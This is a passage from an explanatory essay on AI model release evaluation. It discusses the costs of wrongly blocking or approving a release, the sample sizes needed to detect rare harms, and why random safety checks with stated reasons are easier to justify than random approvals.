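The mistake probabilities give equal weight to blocking a safe release and approving an unsafe one. Suppose instead that approving an unsafe release is L times as bad as blocking a safe one. After a successful capability check with fixed facts, approval is the better choice only if 15L is less than 70, which means L must be below about 4.7. If the evaluator also had time to check safeguards, the limit would rise to 14.

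Kaur considers a regulator that sets L at 100. In the example, this regulator should refuse everyone unless it can check all three claims, because even the 5 per cent chance of poor security is too high. Checking or approving at random would not change that. The evaluator needs more time, or a penalty that makes false claims much rarer.

Better evidence can also take a lot of work. If Kaur's regulator starts out considering a given harm rate and half that rate equally likely, it would need 915 clean prompts when the higher rate is 1 per cent, 9,204 when it is 0.1 per cent and 92,097 when it is 0.01 per cent. For very rare harms, the evaluator would have to rely on other kinds of evidence.

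Refusing a safe release may deprive patients, businesses and researchers of a useful tool. But the evaluator can approve it later if more tests go well, whereas nobody can reliably recover stolen weights. Navaie argues that the evidence for a safety claim should be stronger when failure would be more severe and harder to reverse. On that principle, postponing a release for a second check is often better than immediately approving it or refusing it for good. The delay should have a limit, or the evaluator could avoid difficult decisions by repeatedly asking for more evidence.

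### Giving reasons and treating like cases alike

In many legal systems, a public authority must give reasons for its decisions and treat like cases alike. Random approval is hard to reconcile with either duty. Suppose two developers submit equally good evidence, and the evaluator approves one and refuses the other by random draw. The evaluator cannot identify anything the second developer should have done differently, and an appeal court could not judge whether the refusal was right on the evidence.

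Giving both developers the same chance and publishing the odds in advance does little to justify refusing one that has met the standard, unless the number of releases is limited. Authorities use lotteries to share out scarce things, such as places at a popular school, but approving one safe model does not normally prevent the evaluator from approving another.

A private auditor may not have the same legal duties, but professional standards can impose similar ones. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to explain their reasoning in their reports, apply their procedures consistently, and give companies a chance to correct factual errors. An auditor could describe a random refusal accurately in its report, but the company would have no error to correct.

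Random checks are easier to defend because the evaluator can base a refusal on what it finds. If it checks security and finds that outsiders can copy the weights, it can give that as the reason, and the developer can challenge the finding. The draw determines only which claim the evaluator checks. Developers in the same position should face the same odds of a check, and any higher odds for a developer with a poor record should follow a published rule.

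Two developers whose models have the same security flaw may get different decisions because the evaluator checked security for only one of them. The refused developer has a weak complaint, since it did not deserve approval, but the public has a stronger one because the other developer's unsafe model is now in use. To avoid giving false reassurance, the evaluator can state in each approval which claim it checked and which two it did not. If each draw is independent, this disclosure does not help developers predict the next check.
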